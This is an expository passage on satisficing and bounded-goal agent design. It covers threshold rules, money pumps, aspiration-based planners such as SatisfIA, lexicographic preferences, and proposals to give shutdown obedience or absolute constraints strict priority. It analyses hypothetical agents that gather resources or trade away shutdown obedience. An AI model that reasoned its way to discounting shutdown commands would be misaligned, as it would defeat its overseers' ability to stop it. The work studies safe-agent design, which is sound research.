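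The ranking with ties is the only one that fits the agent's choices from lists. Rubinstein and Salant started by giving their satisficer a strict preference for better options, but its choices don't reveal that preference above the threshold. An agent that is indifferent between acceptable options therefore chooses the same way as one that prefers better options but settles, and telling them apart takes other evidence, such as their code. *We Are Optimizers*, a critique of philosophical defences of satisficing, similarly objects that the difference between satisficing and optimising is a matter of "invisible decision making".

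Picking at random amounts to shuffling the options and taking the first acceptable one. If every order is equally likely, each acceptable option is equally likely to be picked. Other ways of shuffling can mislead an observer. Suppose the agent meets three acceptable options in the order 9, 12, 20 half the time and 20, 12, 9 the other half. Given any two of them, it takes each half the time, but given all three, it never takes 12.

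### Whoever writes the list

Someone who controls the order of the options can choose which acceptable one the agent gets. For example, they can leave it with nine clips by putting the nine-clip option first. They can't make it take eight if the list contains an acceptable option.

Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, gives a commercial example. In 1981, American Airlines found that 53% of travel agents' bookings were for the flight at the top of the list, and almost 92% were for a flight on the first screen. American ran Sabre, the dominant booking system, so it had a reason to manipulate the order. Smaller airlines alleged that American and United were doing so, and the US government responded by regulating the displays.

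Salant shows that a chooser needs a lot of memory to be immune to this. He models the chooser as a machine that reads the options one at a time, and counts the memory states it needs. Taking the first acceptable option needs one state, because the machine only has to record that it hasn't stopped yet. Maximising over n possible options needs n − 1 states, because the machine has to store the best option so far. Any rule that uses fewer states than maximising depends on the order of the options.

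This may help explain why busy people satisfice, but a powerful AI system is unlikely to be short of memory in this sense. Its designer would be accepting order-dependence for the sake of a limited goal. Rubinstein and Salant point out that a list can be internal rather than set by an outsider, as when research topics occur to someone one after another. For a planning system, the list is the order in which its own search produces plans, and a designer who can't predict that order can't predict which acceptable plan the system will carry out.

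### From twenty clips down to nine

Suppose the agent already holds twenty clips and a trader offers swaps. An agent that stops at the first acceptable option is safe from money pumps, because twenty clips are acceptable and it has no reason to consider anything else. An agent that picks at random is vulnerable if it picks again with every offer.

The trader offers the agent nineteen clips for its twenty. Both amounts pass the test, so the agent tosses a coin. If it refuses, the trader repeats the offer. Once it accepts, the trader offers eighteen, and so on. Getting the agent down to nine clips this way takes eleven swaps and an average of 22 offers. If the trader offers nine at the start, it takes two offers on average. After that the trader can get nothing more, because eight clips fail the test and the agent always refuses them.

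The agent can therefore lose at most the clips it holds above its threshold, here eleven, whereas Gustafsson's victim with circular preferences could lose over $1,000,000. But this limit applies only to a single stock of clips, so an agent that makes eleven surplus clips a day and keeps trading can lose eleven a day.

The limit also depends on the threshold being a fixed number. If "good enough" means at least half as good as the best option in view, the trader can move the agent down from twenty clips to ten, then to five, three, two and finally one. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) rejects comparative thresholds in ethics for a different reason, which is that they imply that someone who could relieve all of another person's intense pain without sacrificing anything would do no wrong by relieving only a reasonable share of it. It presents an absolute threshold as attractive for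 pleasure and pain, so that nobody has a duty to improve a life that is already going reasonably well.

Whether the agent has lost anything depends on what it prefers. The indifferent agent has given up nothing it cares about. The settling agent would rather have twenty clips and could have kept them for free by refusing every offer, so it has followed a dominated strategy. It went wrong by not acting on its preferences. The preferences themselves are complete and contain no cycles, since it always prefers more clips to fewer.

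### Never going back down

Thornley's policy for agents with preference gaps was never to choose anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. This policy doesn't help the indifferent agent, which likes all acceptable numbers of clips equally. That agent still ends up with nine, though it doesn't consider this a loss.

The policy gives the settling agent some protection. When the trader first offers nineteen clips for twenty, the agent hasn't turned anything down yet, so the policy allows the swap. After giving up twenty, the agent can't accept eighteen or fewer, so it loses only one clip. But a trader who knows about the policy will open with an offer of nine and collect all eleven clips at once. Thornley's agent avoids this problem because it never takes the less preferred of two available options.

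The remedy is to make the policy cover whatever the agent would give up in the current swap. The settling agent then keeps its twenty clips. It needs no memory for this, because it only has to compare the offer with what it holds.

Remembering earlier refusals can even make this agent worse off. Suppose it holds twelve clips, turns down twenty as more than it needs, and is later offered fifteen. Fifteen is better than twelve but worse than the twenty it refused, so the full policy forbids the swap. An agent that only refused swaps that would leave it with fewer clips could accept.

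Memory matters when the agent can't rank some of its options. If it can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album, two swaps can leave it worse off even though neither swap gives it something it considers worse. Such an agent may have to remember several refused options, because there may be no best one, whereas an agent that can rank everything only has to remember the best. Even so, tracking the best of n possible refusals takes roughly as many of Salant's memory states as maximising does, so satisficing with this policy is no longer much simpler than maximising.

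None of this turns the agent into a maximiser, since it can still hold twelve clips and decline twenty for ever. It no longer loses what it has, but if it really prefers twenty, declining a free improvement is still a dominated strategy.

### Slote's moderate person

The philosopher Michael Slote argues that declining a free improvement can be rational. He defended this view in lectures before publishing his best-known statement of it, the 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*. *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (Slote 1985) describes someone who is neither hungry nor full in the middle of the afternoon. The person would enjoy a free snack from the refrigerator next to the desk, but feels fine without one and doesn't take it. In another example, a fairy-tale hero with one wish asks for enough money to live comfortably, although he could have asked for far more.

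Slote goes further than the economists. Simon's satisficing firm doesn't search for the best option, but if it knows of several that meet its aspiration level, it takes the best of them. Slote's moderate person sometimes rejects the better option even when it is readily available.

Philip Pettit objected that such a person has a reason to choose moderate wealth, but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote first replied that people can rationally choose between two equally good options without a reason to favour either. This is true, but it only defends an agent who is indifferent between the options, and Pettit was talking about choosing a worse one. Slote also replied that "much more than I need" can itself be a reason to turn down great wealth, at least for a person of moderate temperament.

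The second reply works better, but it changes which agent Slote is defending. He distinguishes what a person wants from what is good for that person. People who sacrifice themselves for others, for example, may want something that is bad for them. Similarly, the hero of the fairy tale admits that more money would make him better off but doesn't want it. In decision theory, preferences are supposed to cover everything the agent cares about, so the hero does not prefer the larger fortune. He is closer to the indifferent agent than to the settling one, and he can't lose anything he wants to a money pump.

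Slote also stops short of defending the plainest case of settling for less. If a house seller has firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 at the same time, Slote thinks a moderate person could take the $90,000, since they might need the extra money one day. This example doesn't support an agent that trades twenty clips for nine.

*How to think about satisficing* argues that defenders and critics of satisficing have been discussing two different kinds of choice. In the first, a person aims at the best but chooses something less good because another consideration weighs against the best option. In the second, a person rejects the better option simply because the good-enough one provides what they really want. According to the paper, defenders tend to argue only that the first kind can be appropriate, while critics attack the second.

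In many everyday examples, people who seem to settle for less may be doing what is best for them overall. Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of a collection of essays, describes Kate, who has had a nice meal and turns down a friend's chocolates. She forgoes some enjoyment, but this may be best for her overall if she is watching her weight. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, responds similarly to Slote's argument in *Beyond Optimizing* that someone bent on getting the most out of every situation will suffer anxieties that a more casual person avoids. Schmidtz agrees, but thinks this counts only against optimising each part of one's life separately. Someone who wanted their life as a whole to go as well as possible would settle for a satisfactory toothpaste and turn their attention to other things.

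Schmidtz also separates satisficing from moderation. Moderation concerns how much a person wants, while satisficing is a way of pursuing what they want. Someone who will be satisfied only with a million dollars by the age of thirty is a satisficer with immoderate wants, and someone with modest wants may look for the best way to meet them. Satisficing is therefore a limit on the rule of choice, while moderation is a limit inside the utility function. Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of satisficing when the agent has already ranked its options, but he defends it as a rule for when to stop looking.

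### When to stop looking

The first-acceptable rule does best in search problems, and in some of them it is optimal. Schmidtz says an optimiser stops searching when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the value of finding it, is less than what it would lose by looking further.

Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and seeing each offer costs c. The agent can go on for as long as it likes, and it wants the highest value it can get after paying for the search. If it has an offer worth s, the next one is better with probability 1 − s, and when it is better, it is better by (1 − s)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − s)²/2. The agent should stop once this is no more than c, so it should accept the first offer worth at least

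s = 1 − √(2c).

With a search cost of 0.02, the level is 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. A lower or a higher level does worse:

| Accepts anything from | Average number of offers | Average search cost | Average value accepted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

An agent that takes the first offer above 0.8 still values every increase between 0.8 and 1. It stops only because the next increase isn't worth what it would take to get it. If offers of 0.85 and 0.95 arrived together, it would take the 0.95. The calculation therefore supports taking the first acceptable offer as a method of getting more, but it doesn't support having a goal that stops at 0.8.

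The acceptance level also rises as the cost of search falls. At a cost of 0.0002 per offer it is 0.98, and at 0.000002 it is 0.998. When search costs nothing, only the maximum is good enough. Slote's lectures include a seller in this position, who has a firm bid and can wait a few days for a better one at no cost or risk, but accepts at once anyway. Optimal stopping doesn't justify that choice. Nor can a designer rely on it to make a fast, capable machine settle for nine clips, since the machine's cost of searching through plans may be close to zero.

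The formula also requires the agent to know its search costs and the distribution of offers, and people often don't. Schmidtz notes that finding the optimal stopping point takes a search of its own, which may take more effort than the original decision is worth. In such cases a fixed threshold can be sensible even though nobody has shown it to be optimal. He mentions a philosopher who listed desirable features, resolved to take the first house with at least 85% of them, and bought the first house he looked at.

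A sensible method can still produce a poor choice. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a traveller looking for a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, and has at least three stars and a continental breakfast. The traveller passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely satisfactory one near the top of the price range. Followers of Simon tend to count the booking as rational because a rational method produced it. Thorstad prefers to judge the method and the booking separately. On his view, the traveller may have been right to search this way and still have booked the wrong room, and would probably switch if shown both rooms side by side.

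## Aspiration levels that change with experience

As Simon suggested, the level that an agent counts as good enough can move with experience. Behavioural psychologists have long used models in which an agent learns by comparing the results of its past actions with an aspiration level, and Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) survey how such models apply to repeated games. A simple formula for a level that moves is

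new level = (1 − r) × old level + r × latest result,

where r is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of adjustment. If r is 0.1 and the level is 10, a result of 20 raises the level to 11, and a result of 0 lowers it to 9.

### The patient buyer

Suppose a seller has an aspiration level of 10, accepts any offer at or above the current level, and counts a round without an offer as a result of 0. A buyer who is willing to pay 10 makes no offer for five rounds. The seller's level falls by 10% each round, reaching about 5.9 after the fifth. The buyer then offers 6, and the seller accepts.

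Making no bid lowers the seller's aspiration level more than making low bids does. If the buyer had bid 4 in every round, the level would still have been about 7.5 after five rounds, and it could never have fallen below 4. The level also stays low after the sale. Selling at 6 raises it only to 5.91, so if the seller has more to sell, the buyer can start from there next time.

Whether this shows that the seller is irrational depends on why the level fell. One kind of seller lowers it after learning that the market is worse than expected. In the search problem with offers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.02 per offer, the best acceptance level was 0.8. If the seller discovers that offers only go up to 0.5, the same calculation gives a level of about 0.36. The seller still wants as much money as possible, and only the forecast has changed. A buyer can fool this seller by making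 the market look worse than it is, but Gustafsson doesn't count losing to someone who knows more as a sign of irrationality.

Another kind of seller comes to want less. This seller's level is the lowest price at which selling is better than keeping the goods, and it falls after every silent round, whatever the reason for the silence. We can distinguish the two sellers by telling them that the buyer was holding back. The first seller's level then goes back up, while the second seller's stays at 5.9.

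The second seller can lose money even knowing exactly what is coming. The buyer announces that he will stay silent for five rounds and then offer 6, unless the seller pays him a small fee now to go away. Today the seller would rather keep the goods and lose the fee than sell for 6, but foresees accepting 6 after five silent rounds. So the seller pays, although refusing the later offer would have kept the goods for free. This doesn't work on the seller who learns, because silence announced in advance is no evidence about the market.

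Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) likewise note in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* that an aspiration level can be based on a need or on knowledge of the environment. An animal that must eat about once every two days needs a feeding ground that has food at least half the time. An agent that knows roughly how good its two best options are can instead set the level between them, so that only the best option is good enough.

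Their own agent has a fixed level. It scores each action by multiplying the number of tries by the average result minus the level, and it picks the action with the highest score. They prove that the agent eventually settles on an action above the level, if there is one. But the level affects how the agent ranks actions. Suppose one action has succeeded in 8 of 20 tries and another in 3 of 5. With a level of 0.7, the scores are −6 and −0.5, so the agent picks the second action. With a level of 0.3, they are 2 and 1.5, so it picks the first. Changing the level could therefore change the agent's choice without any new evidence about either action.

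### Two targets and an endless trade

An agent with two fixed targets can behave as if its aspirations were changing, because which target it pursues depends on what it holds. Suppose an agent wants at least nine clips and at least nine staples, and accepts any trade that lets it meet a target it is missing. It has ten clips and five staples.

A trader offers (5, 10) in exchange for (10, 5) and a $1 fee. The agent is short of staples, so it accepts. Now it is short of clips, so it accepts when the trader offers (10, 5) back for another $1. It then has its original goods and $2 less. Because the goods come back after every second trade, the trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money. By contrast, the agent that picked at random among acceptable options could lose only its surplus clips.

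Foresight helps if the agent knows when the offers will end. With two offers to come, it can see that accepting both would leave it where it started but $2 poorer, so it refuses the first and accepts the second, paying once for the bundle it now prefers. If the series has no known end, the agent has no last decision to reason backwards from.

The agent that pays to swap the bundles goes wrong because it counts the target it would newly meet and ignores the one it would newly miss. An agent can have two targets without making this mistake. If it maximises min(clips, 9) + min(staples, 9), it gives both bundles a utility of 14, so it won't pay to swap them.

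### Reference points and loss aversion

Economists study preferences that depend on what a person already has or is used to. The best-known theory is by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who measure gains and losses from a reference point. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) reviews the evidence and proposes a simpler theory. In a classic experiment, Jack Knetsch gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar. When they were allowed to swap a few minutes later, people had a marked tendency to keep what they had been given.

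The reference point could be what someone owns or what they usually consume. Munro and Sugden mention a person who buys a newspaper every morning. If the person's reference point includes today's paper before they have bought it, the theory has the same form as economists' models of habit, in which past consumption changes what a person wants. That is close to an aspiration level that rises with success.

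In the simplest version of Tversky and Kahneman's theory, a person scores a swap by adding up the value of the change in each good. Loss aversion means that losing some amount of a good matters more than gaining the same amount. For example, suppose each unit gained adds 1 to the score and each unit lost subtracts 2. Someone who has (10, 5) refuses a swap to (5, 10) because it scores 5 − 10 = −5. Someone who starts with (5, 10) refuses the opposite swap for the same reason.

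Loss aversion therefore prevents the two-target pump. A person who swaps and then swaps back gains and loses the same amount of each good, and since every loss outweighs the matching gain, the two swaps can't both have positive scores. Munro and Sugden point out that a person who would make both swaps shows the opposite of the attachment to the status quo found in experiments.

Longer cycles are still possible if people also have diminishing sensitivity to losses, meaning that a second lost unit hurts less than the first. Munro and Sugden give an example with three bundles of two goods:

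| Swap | Value of change in good 1 | Value of change in good 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) to (2, 2) | 12 | −10 | 2 |
| (2, 2) to (3, 1) | 12 | −10 | 2 |
| (3, 1) to (1, 3) | −14 | 17 | 3 |

The person is loss-averse about both goods. Losing one unit of good 1 would count as a loss of 13, which is more than the gain of 12 from getting one. But losing two units at once counts as a loss of only 14, while getting them one at a time counted as a total gain of 24. If each unit lost always counted the same, the losses around any closed loop would outweigh the gains, and the person would refuse at least one of the swaps.

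Munro and Sugden know of no evidence that people trade in cycles of this kind, and they find that diminishing sensitivity to losses isn't needed to explain the experiments on consumer choice. Their theory replaces it with a condition that rules out cycles directly. The condition is that a person who would willingly trade from one bundle to another, through any number of steps, does not then strictly prefer the first bundle.

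Munro and Sugden show that, with this condition and some standard assumptions, a person who keeps trading at fixed prices and takes a reasonable share of the available gains each time gets closer and closer to bundles that are best when the bundle itself is the reference point. This holds even though the person never foresees how trading will change their reference point. So preferences can shift with experience without being exploitable by a money pump. But Munro and Sugden assume this condition, partly because they expect people in markets to learn to avoid exploitation. The designer of an artificial agent would have to build the condition into the agent.

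### Passing an aspiration forward

SatisfIA, Heitzig's project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works on planners like those of Dima and colleagues, which adjust their aspirations at every step to keep to an original target. In the basic version, the user specifies an expected total, and the agent tries to get exactly that total on average. An agent told to get at least that much could still maximise.

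The project's post *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* explains the method with a robot butler that shops for apples. The market sells one or two packs of three. If the butler walks there, it can get any average from three to six apples. Public transport reaches the market in time only two times out of three, so the average can be anything from two to four. If the butler stays at home, it gets none.

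Suppose the target is 2.5 apples and the butler takes public transport. The target is a quarter of the way from two to four, and the butler keeps its aspiration at the same relative position in whatever range it faces next. If it reaches the market in time, the range is three to six, so its new aspiration is 3.75. If it arrives too late, its aspiration is zero. The average is ⅔ × 3.75 + ⅓ × 0 = 2.5, which matches the original target. At the market, the butler can achieve an average of 3.75 by buying one pack with probability ¾ and two packs with probability ¼.

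The butler's aspiration rises after good luck and falls after bad luck, like the level in the formula at the start. But the original target determines every later aspiration, and the cuts after bad luck exactly balance the increases after good luck. The post proves that the expected total always equals the target, assuming, as Dima and colleagues' proof does, that the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. At each step, the agent mixes its actions in proportions that preserve the average. After seeing what happened, it keeps its aspiration at the same relative position, which preserves the average again.

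The more obvious method, subtracting the rewards received so far from the agent's target, can fail. Dumas and Heitzig's *Aspiration-based Q-learning* gives an example with a target of 10. Half the time the first step yields 15, and the agent can't give any of it back. Otherwise it yields 1, and the agent goes on to collect the remaining 9. The average total is 12.5. To bring it down to 10, the agent would have to aim for a total of 5 in the second case.

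Meeting a target on average isn't enough to make an agent safe. The SatisfIA post notes that an agent could also meet any achievable target by tossing a weighted coin at the start, then either maximising or minimising the total for the whole task. If its task were to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, it might randomise between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions. One of Dima and colleagues' criteria for choosing among them is to avoid situations in which the agent could make its surroundings very unpredictable, either deliberately or by malfunctioning.

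### Guarantees and tests

In Dima and colleagues' version, a user can set targets for several quantities, and the agent never has to convert them into a single score. For example, the user could ask for a total of ten apples and oranges at no more than €1 each.

Their tests are small. In one illustrated run, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid for ten steps while tracking two quantities, and its final aspiration was still inside the original target set. They also ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, to count the candidate plans the algorithm had to try before it found enough to work with. The average was always less than twice the number of quantities plus one. This is encouraging about how much computation the algorithm needs, but none of the tests involved a trader trying to exploit the agent.

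The planner needs a model of its environment. Dumas and Heitzig's earlier agents learned by trial and error instead. This gave promising results when the agents repeatedly chose among a few options with uncertain rewards, but it fell short in more complex settings. A learning agent that rescales its aspirations needs accurate estimates of how much each action will yield, whereas one that maximises only needs to know which action is best.

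Early in training, the agents underestimated future rewards and so took maximising actions, whatever their target. Later they learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each episode to bring the total back down. In the first experiments, subtracting past rewards gave more stable results than rescaling. When the researchers trained the upper and lower estimates separately, rescaling matched subtraction in two of the environments after a million steps, but performance remained poor on the simple task of crossing an empty grid.

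### The two exploits again

A planner of this kind is only partly protected from the patient buyer. Suppose someone secretly stops the butler's transport every time. The butler still believes it has a two-in-three chance of arriving, so it may set out, fail and lower its aspiration to zero. It then gets no apples, although its target was 2.5, because the guarantee holds only if the planner's model is correct.

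The damage need not carry over to the next trip, since the household sets a new target each time. In the post's example, the household eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so it asks for 26 minus its current stock. Withholding apples therefore raises the next target, from the usual 21 to 26 if a failed trip leaves the stock at zero. But if the household set each target by averaging recent results, the butler would have the same weakness as the seller.

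Whether the two-target pump works depends on what the user includes in the target. An agent that can hold only (10, 5) or (5, 10) can't average nine of both goods, so the guarantee doesn't cover the original targets. It can average at least seven of each by ending with each bundle half the time. If the user specifies only the goods, the agent may swap back and forth a hundred times, paying $1 each time, as long as the final averages are right. If the user also limits expected fees to 50 cents, the agent can meet all three conditions by making a single swap with probability one half. This limit caps the agent's average fees, but the agent still always ends up with only five of one good.

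## A capped main goal with strict priority over everything else

A user who limits the butler's fees has to decide how high the limit should be. Ranking the two aims may seem simpler, with getting the apples if at all possible first and spending as little as possible second. A paperclip agent with this kind of ranking would maximise the probability of having at least nine clips, and use expected cost only to choose between plans that tie on that probability. Its main goal is capped because nothing counts as better than success, and has strict priority because no saving can make up for even a tiny drop in the chance of success.

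Preferences of this kind are lexicographic, meaning that they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the example of an agent that first tries to achieve a goal and then tries to do so quickly. They build on the mathematician Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that an agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence exactly when its preferences can be represented by a list of utilities, whose expected values it compares in order until it finds a difference. If one utility is enough, the agent also satisfies Continuity and is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The paperclip agent needs two, the step utility and then minus the cost, so Continuity is the only one of the four axioms it violates.

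### Two ways to violate Continuity

Gustafsson shows that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms can violate Continuity in only two ways. When it strictly ranks three options, either every mixture of the best and the worst beats the middle one, or every mixture loses to it. The paperclip agent does both:

| Best | Middle | Worst | Mixtures of best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clips for free | No clips, nothing spent | No clips, $1,000 spent | All beat the middle option |
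| Nine clips for free | Nine clips for $1,000 | No clips, nothing spent | All lose to the middle option |

In the first row, the middle option has no chance of success, so the agent prefers any mixture that has some chance. In the second row, the middle option is certain to succeed, so the agent rejects any mixture that might fail. Shakerinava and colleagues use the second pattern to define an "infinitely bad" outcome. Adding any chance, however small, of that outcome to a safe gamble makes it worse than every other safe gamble.

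### The Lexi-Optimist and the Lexi-Pessimist

Gustafsson builds an exploit for each violation. In the Lexi-Optimist Pump, the agent starts with no clips and no chance of getting any. A trader offers it a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of nine clips for $1,000. This raises the probability of success above zero, so the agent buys. If nine clips are worth $9, the ticket costs the trader less than a thousandth of a cent on average. The trader can keep selling tickets, and after a thousand the agent will have paid $1,000,000 for a chance of just under 0.1%.

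In the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, the agent already has a 99.9999% chance of nine clips, and the trader offers to make them certain for $1,000. The agent pays, although it would almost always have got the clips for free. In both pumps, the trader can shrink the change in probability without lowering the price, so the agent would pay the same $1,000 for one chance in a trillion.

Gustafsson calls this almost a money-pump argument because the agent gets a tiny chance of what it wants most in return for its money. The usual rule against paying for something one could keep for free doesn't apply, so Gustafsson relies on the Principle of Limit Unexploitability instead. Under this principle, roughly, an agent should not exchange what it has for a prospect that is arbitrarily likely to be the same thing minus a fixed payment. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the usual rule, but still finds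 it compelling.

No full money pump works on this agent if it has foresight and the series of offers is finite. Because it satisfies Independence, learning something new doesn't reverse its ranking of the plans that are still open. Backward induction therefore leads it to a plan that it ranked highest at the start. The agent never ends up with what it would have had by refusing every offer, minus a payment, because refusing every offer is an available plan that it prefers. Shakerinava and colleagues prove a related result for lexicographic agents that face finitely many states and discount later rewards. Such an agent has a single policy that is best from every starting state and never needs to randomise. Gustafsson mentions a similar agent, which compares gambles by the probability of the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on. It satisfies every axiom except Continuity, and nobody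 can pump it for a sure loss.

So the case against strict priority depends on the weaker principle, which nearly assumes the conclusion. An agent that values success infinitely more than money will gladly pay $1,000 for any chance of success. Gustafsson replies that such an agent would pay any finite sum for an arbitrarily small improvement, which seems fanatical. But he acknowledges in a note that infinite differences in preference may justify this behaviour, and he considers his argument compelling only for agents without them. For agents that satisfy the other axioms, Continuity is what rules out infinite differences, so the argument gives an agent built with strict priority no independent reason to change. It has more force against someone who refuses any risk of death to save a dollar but crosses the road for a cheaper lunch.

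### No ceiling on certainty

A designer can accept that this agent is coherent and still not want to build it. Like Armstrong's recounting agent, it always prefers to be more certain that it has nine clips. It would sacrifice any amount of its other goals to make success slightly more likely, so it also has a reason to gather resources.

If a designer adds a penalty to the utility of Armstrong's agent to restrain it, but the main goal has strict priority, the penalty matters only when two plans have exactly the same probability of success. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate such a tie with a small map on which some states carry a 10% risk. From one state, the agent gives up a high reward because another route is safer. From a second state, both routes are equally safe, so it chooses the more rewarding one. Exact ties are rare outside examples like this. If the agent estimates that one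 plan has a 99.90001% chance of success and another 99.90002%, it will spend its whole budget on the second if necessary, even if the difference is only an estimation error.

### Capping the probability too

The designer could cap the main goal at a 99% probability of success. The agent would then rank plans by min(p, 0.99), where p is the probability of success, and break ties by expected cost. This agent refuses the Lexi-Pessimist offer because 99.9999% is already above the cap. But it still buys the one-in-a-million ticket when it has no other chance of success, and it would pay any sum to get from 98.9999% to 99%.

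Worse, the new cap makes the agent follow a threshold rule with a cost tie-breaker, which violates Independence and lets a trader pump it for a sure loss. For example, suppose a job is certain to succeed if a coin lands heads and has a 98% chance of success if it lands tails. After tails, a trader will offer to raise the chance to 99% for $100. Before the flip, the agent can pay $10 to keep the trader away.

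The agent pays the $10 for the same reason as in the earlier tie-breaker pump. Its overall chance of 99% already counts as enough, but it knows it would buy after tails. Without the cap on probability, it would keep the $10, because buying after tails would raise its overall chance to 99.5%.

Shakerinava and colleagues similarly contrast strict priority with constrained planning, in which an agent pursues one aim subject to a limit on another. Constrained agents violate both Independence and Continuity. Their best policy may require randomising and may depend on their starting state.

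### Putting a price on success

A coherent alternative is to give success a large but finite weight. Suppose the agent's utility is $1,000,000 if it has at least nine clips and zero otherwise, minus whatever it spends. An agent that maximises the expected value of this utility satisfies all four axioms, and if its budget is limited, its utility is bounded. The most it will pay for a rise of Δp in the probability of success is

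$1,000,000 × Δp.

That is $1,000 for a rise of 0.1 percentage points, and $1 for a rise of one in a million. The three designs respond differently to the offers discussed so far:

| Offer | Strict priority | Probability capped at 99% | Success worth $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to go from no chance to one in a million | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| $500 to go from 98.9% to 99% | accepts | accepts | accepts |
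| $1,000 to go from 99.9999% to certainty | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| $10 to keep the trader away before the coin flip | refuses | accepts | refuses |

A finite weight on the main goal can sometimes reproduce strict priority. If the agent can't spend more than $10,000, and any two plans with different chances of success differ by at least 0.1 percentage points, then any weight above $10,000 / 0.001 = $10 million leads to the same choices as strict priority. The weight has to grow as the possible differences in probability shrink, and no finite weight works if they can be arbitrarily small. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a single reward may be enough for a specific task when designers know the environment and it doesn't change.

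The drawback of a finite weight is that the agent will trade some of its main goal for a large enough saving. Shakerinava and colleagues show this with a path to a target near an unsafe region. An agent with strict priority for safety goes around the region, while one with a finite penalty for risk takes a shorter route through part of it. A designer would probably welcome this kind of trade for paperclips. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priority suits only aims that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

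### An absolute duty to shut down

Recent defences of strict priority apply it to safety rather than to an ordinary task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a robot should put obeying a shutdown command above everything else. This goal is also capped, because the robot can't do more than obey.

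Benavoli and colleagues give the robot two utilities, with obedience first and the task second, because adding a bonus for obedience to the task's utility doesn't work. A finite bonus must be larger than anything the robot could gain on the task by disobeying. If the robot has many tasks, the possible gains add up, so the bonus must grow with the number of tasks, which can be arbitrarily large. With an infinite bonus, the robot could no longer compare one obedient action with another. "Non-Archimedean" in their title refers to differences so large that no number of smaller gains can add up to them.

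This argument holds only if the total utility of the tasks can grow without limit. If a designer caps that total at 9, a bonus of 10 for obedience outweighs any number of tasks, so obedience does not need infinite weight. This assumes the robot knows which actions obey the command. When it is uncertain, the finite bonus gives weaker protection, because the robot would accept a ten-percentage-point drop in its chance of obeying in return for slightly more than one unit of task utility.

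A designer may find that unacceptable, but with strict priority, uncertainty would make the robot vulnerable to the Lexi pumps. It would abandon all its tasks to raise the chance that its off switch works by one in a million. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar problem with the rule "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gives this rule strict priority might refuse to drive out for coffee. They consider shutdown easier because the command is relatively clear and designers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. They also assume that people make errors in their preferences about the task but not in those about shutdown.

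If the robot always knows whether an action counts as obeying, the money pumps can't start. But even a clear command may not reach the robot, and the switch may fail. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to implement their two utilities to future work.

### Constraints that ignore small risks

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) defends AI systems with absolute constraints, such as a prohibition on killing, that no amount of good can outweigh. Even driving to the supermarket carries a small risk of killing someone, so Barrington rounds the risks to let such a system do it. The agent calculates how badly each action would violate its duties on average and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some unit. It then compares the rounded figures and uses expected value to break ties. The agent won't pay $1,000 to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk that it already rounds to zero. Near a rounding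 boundary, however, it may still pay any amount for a tiny reduction in risk.

Like the 99% cap, rounding violates Independence, as Barrington shows with an example. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber. It has 100 chambers, exactly one of which is loaded. If it is Chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If it is any other chamber, pulling will only frighten her, and not pulling will do nothing. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but no duty to save lives.

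The 1% risk of killing Amber rounds to zero, so Ronnie pulls the trigger for the sake of the others. But he wouldn't pull it if he knew that Chamber 1 was loaded, because he would be certain to kill her. He also wouldn't pull it if he knew that a different chamber was loaded, because he would frighten her for nothing. So he pulls the trigger even though he would refuse to no matter which chamber he learned was loaded.

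We can turn this into a money pump. A trader will tell Ronnie whether Chamber 1 is loaded unless Ronnie pays him $10. Ronnie knows he won't pull the trigger if the trader tells him. He would rather pay $10 and pull it, so he pays. But he could have listened to the trader and pulled the trigger anyway. The effect on Amber and everyone else would have been the same, and he would have kept his $10.

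Barrington argues that such pumps show only that an agent brings about a worse outcome than it could have, and that absolutists don't judge actions by their outcomes alone. In Ronnie's case, the free plan might have required him to kill Amber knowingly, which his duty forbids. That difference is real, but Amber is equally likely to die under either plan. To defend the payment, an absolutist must say that Ronnie may not kill her knowingly but may pay to stay ignorant and take the same chance of killing her. The formal model doesn't include this distinction unless its outcomes include what Ronnie knows.

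Barrington also denies that the threat of loss would push AI systems to abandon their constraints, because developers can train them on more than outcomes. Suppose a painkiller might cure a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Trainers could punish a system for prescribing it even when it works, because the risk was too high. A system trained this way would gain no reward by dropping the constraint. This is a good answer to the claim that training must produce a system that cares only about outcomes. But the reward is still a single number, and no single number can represent strict priority in general. A system that maximises the reward would at most give the constraint a very large finite weight.

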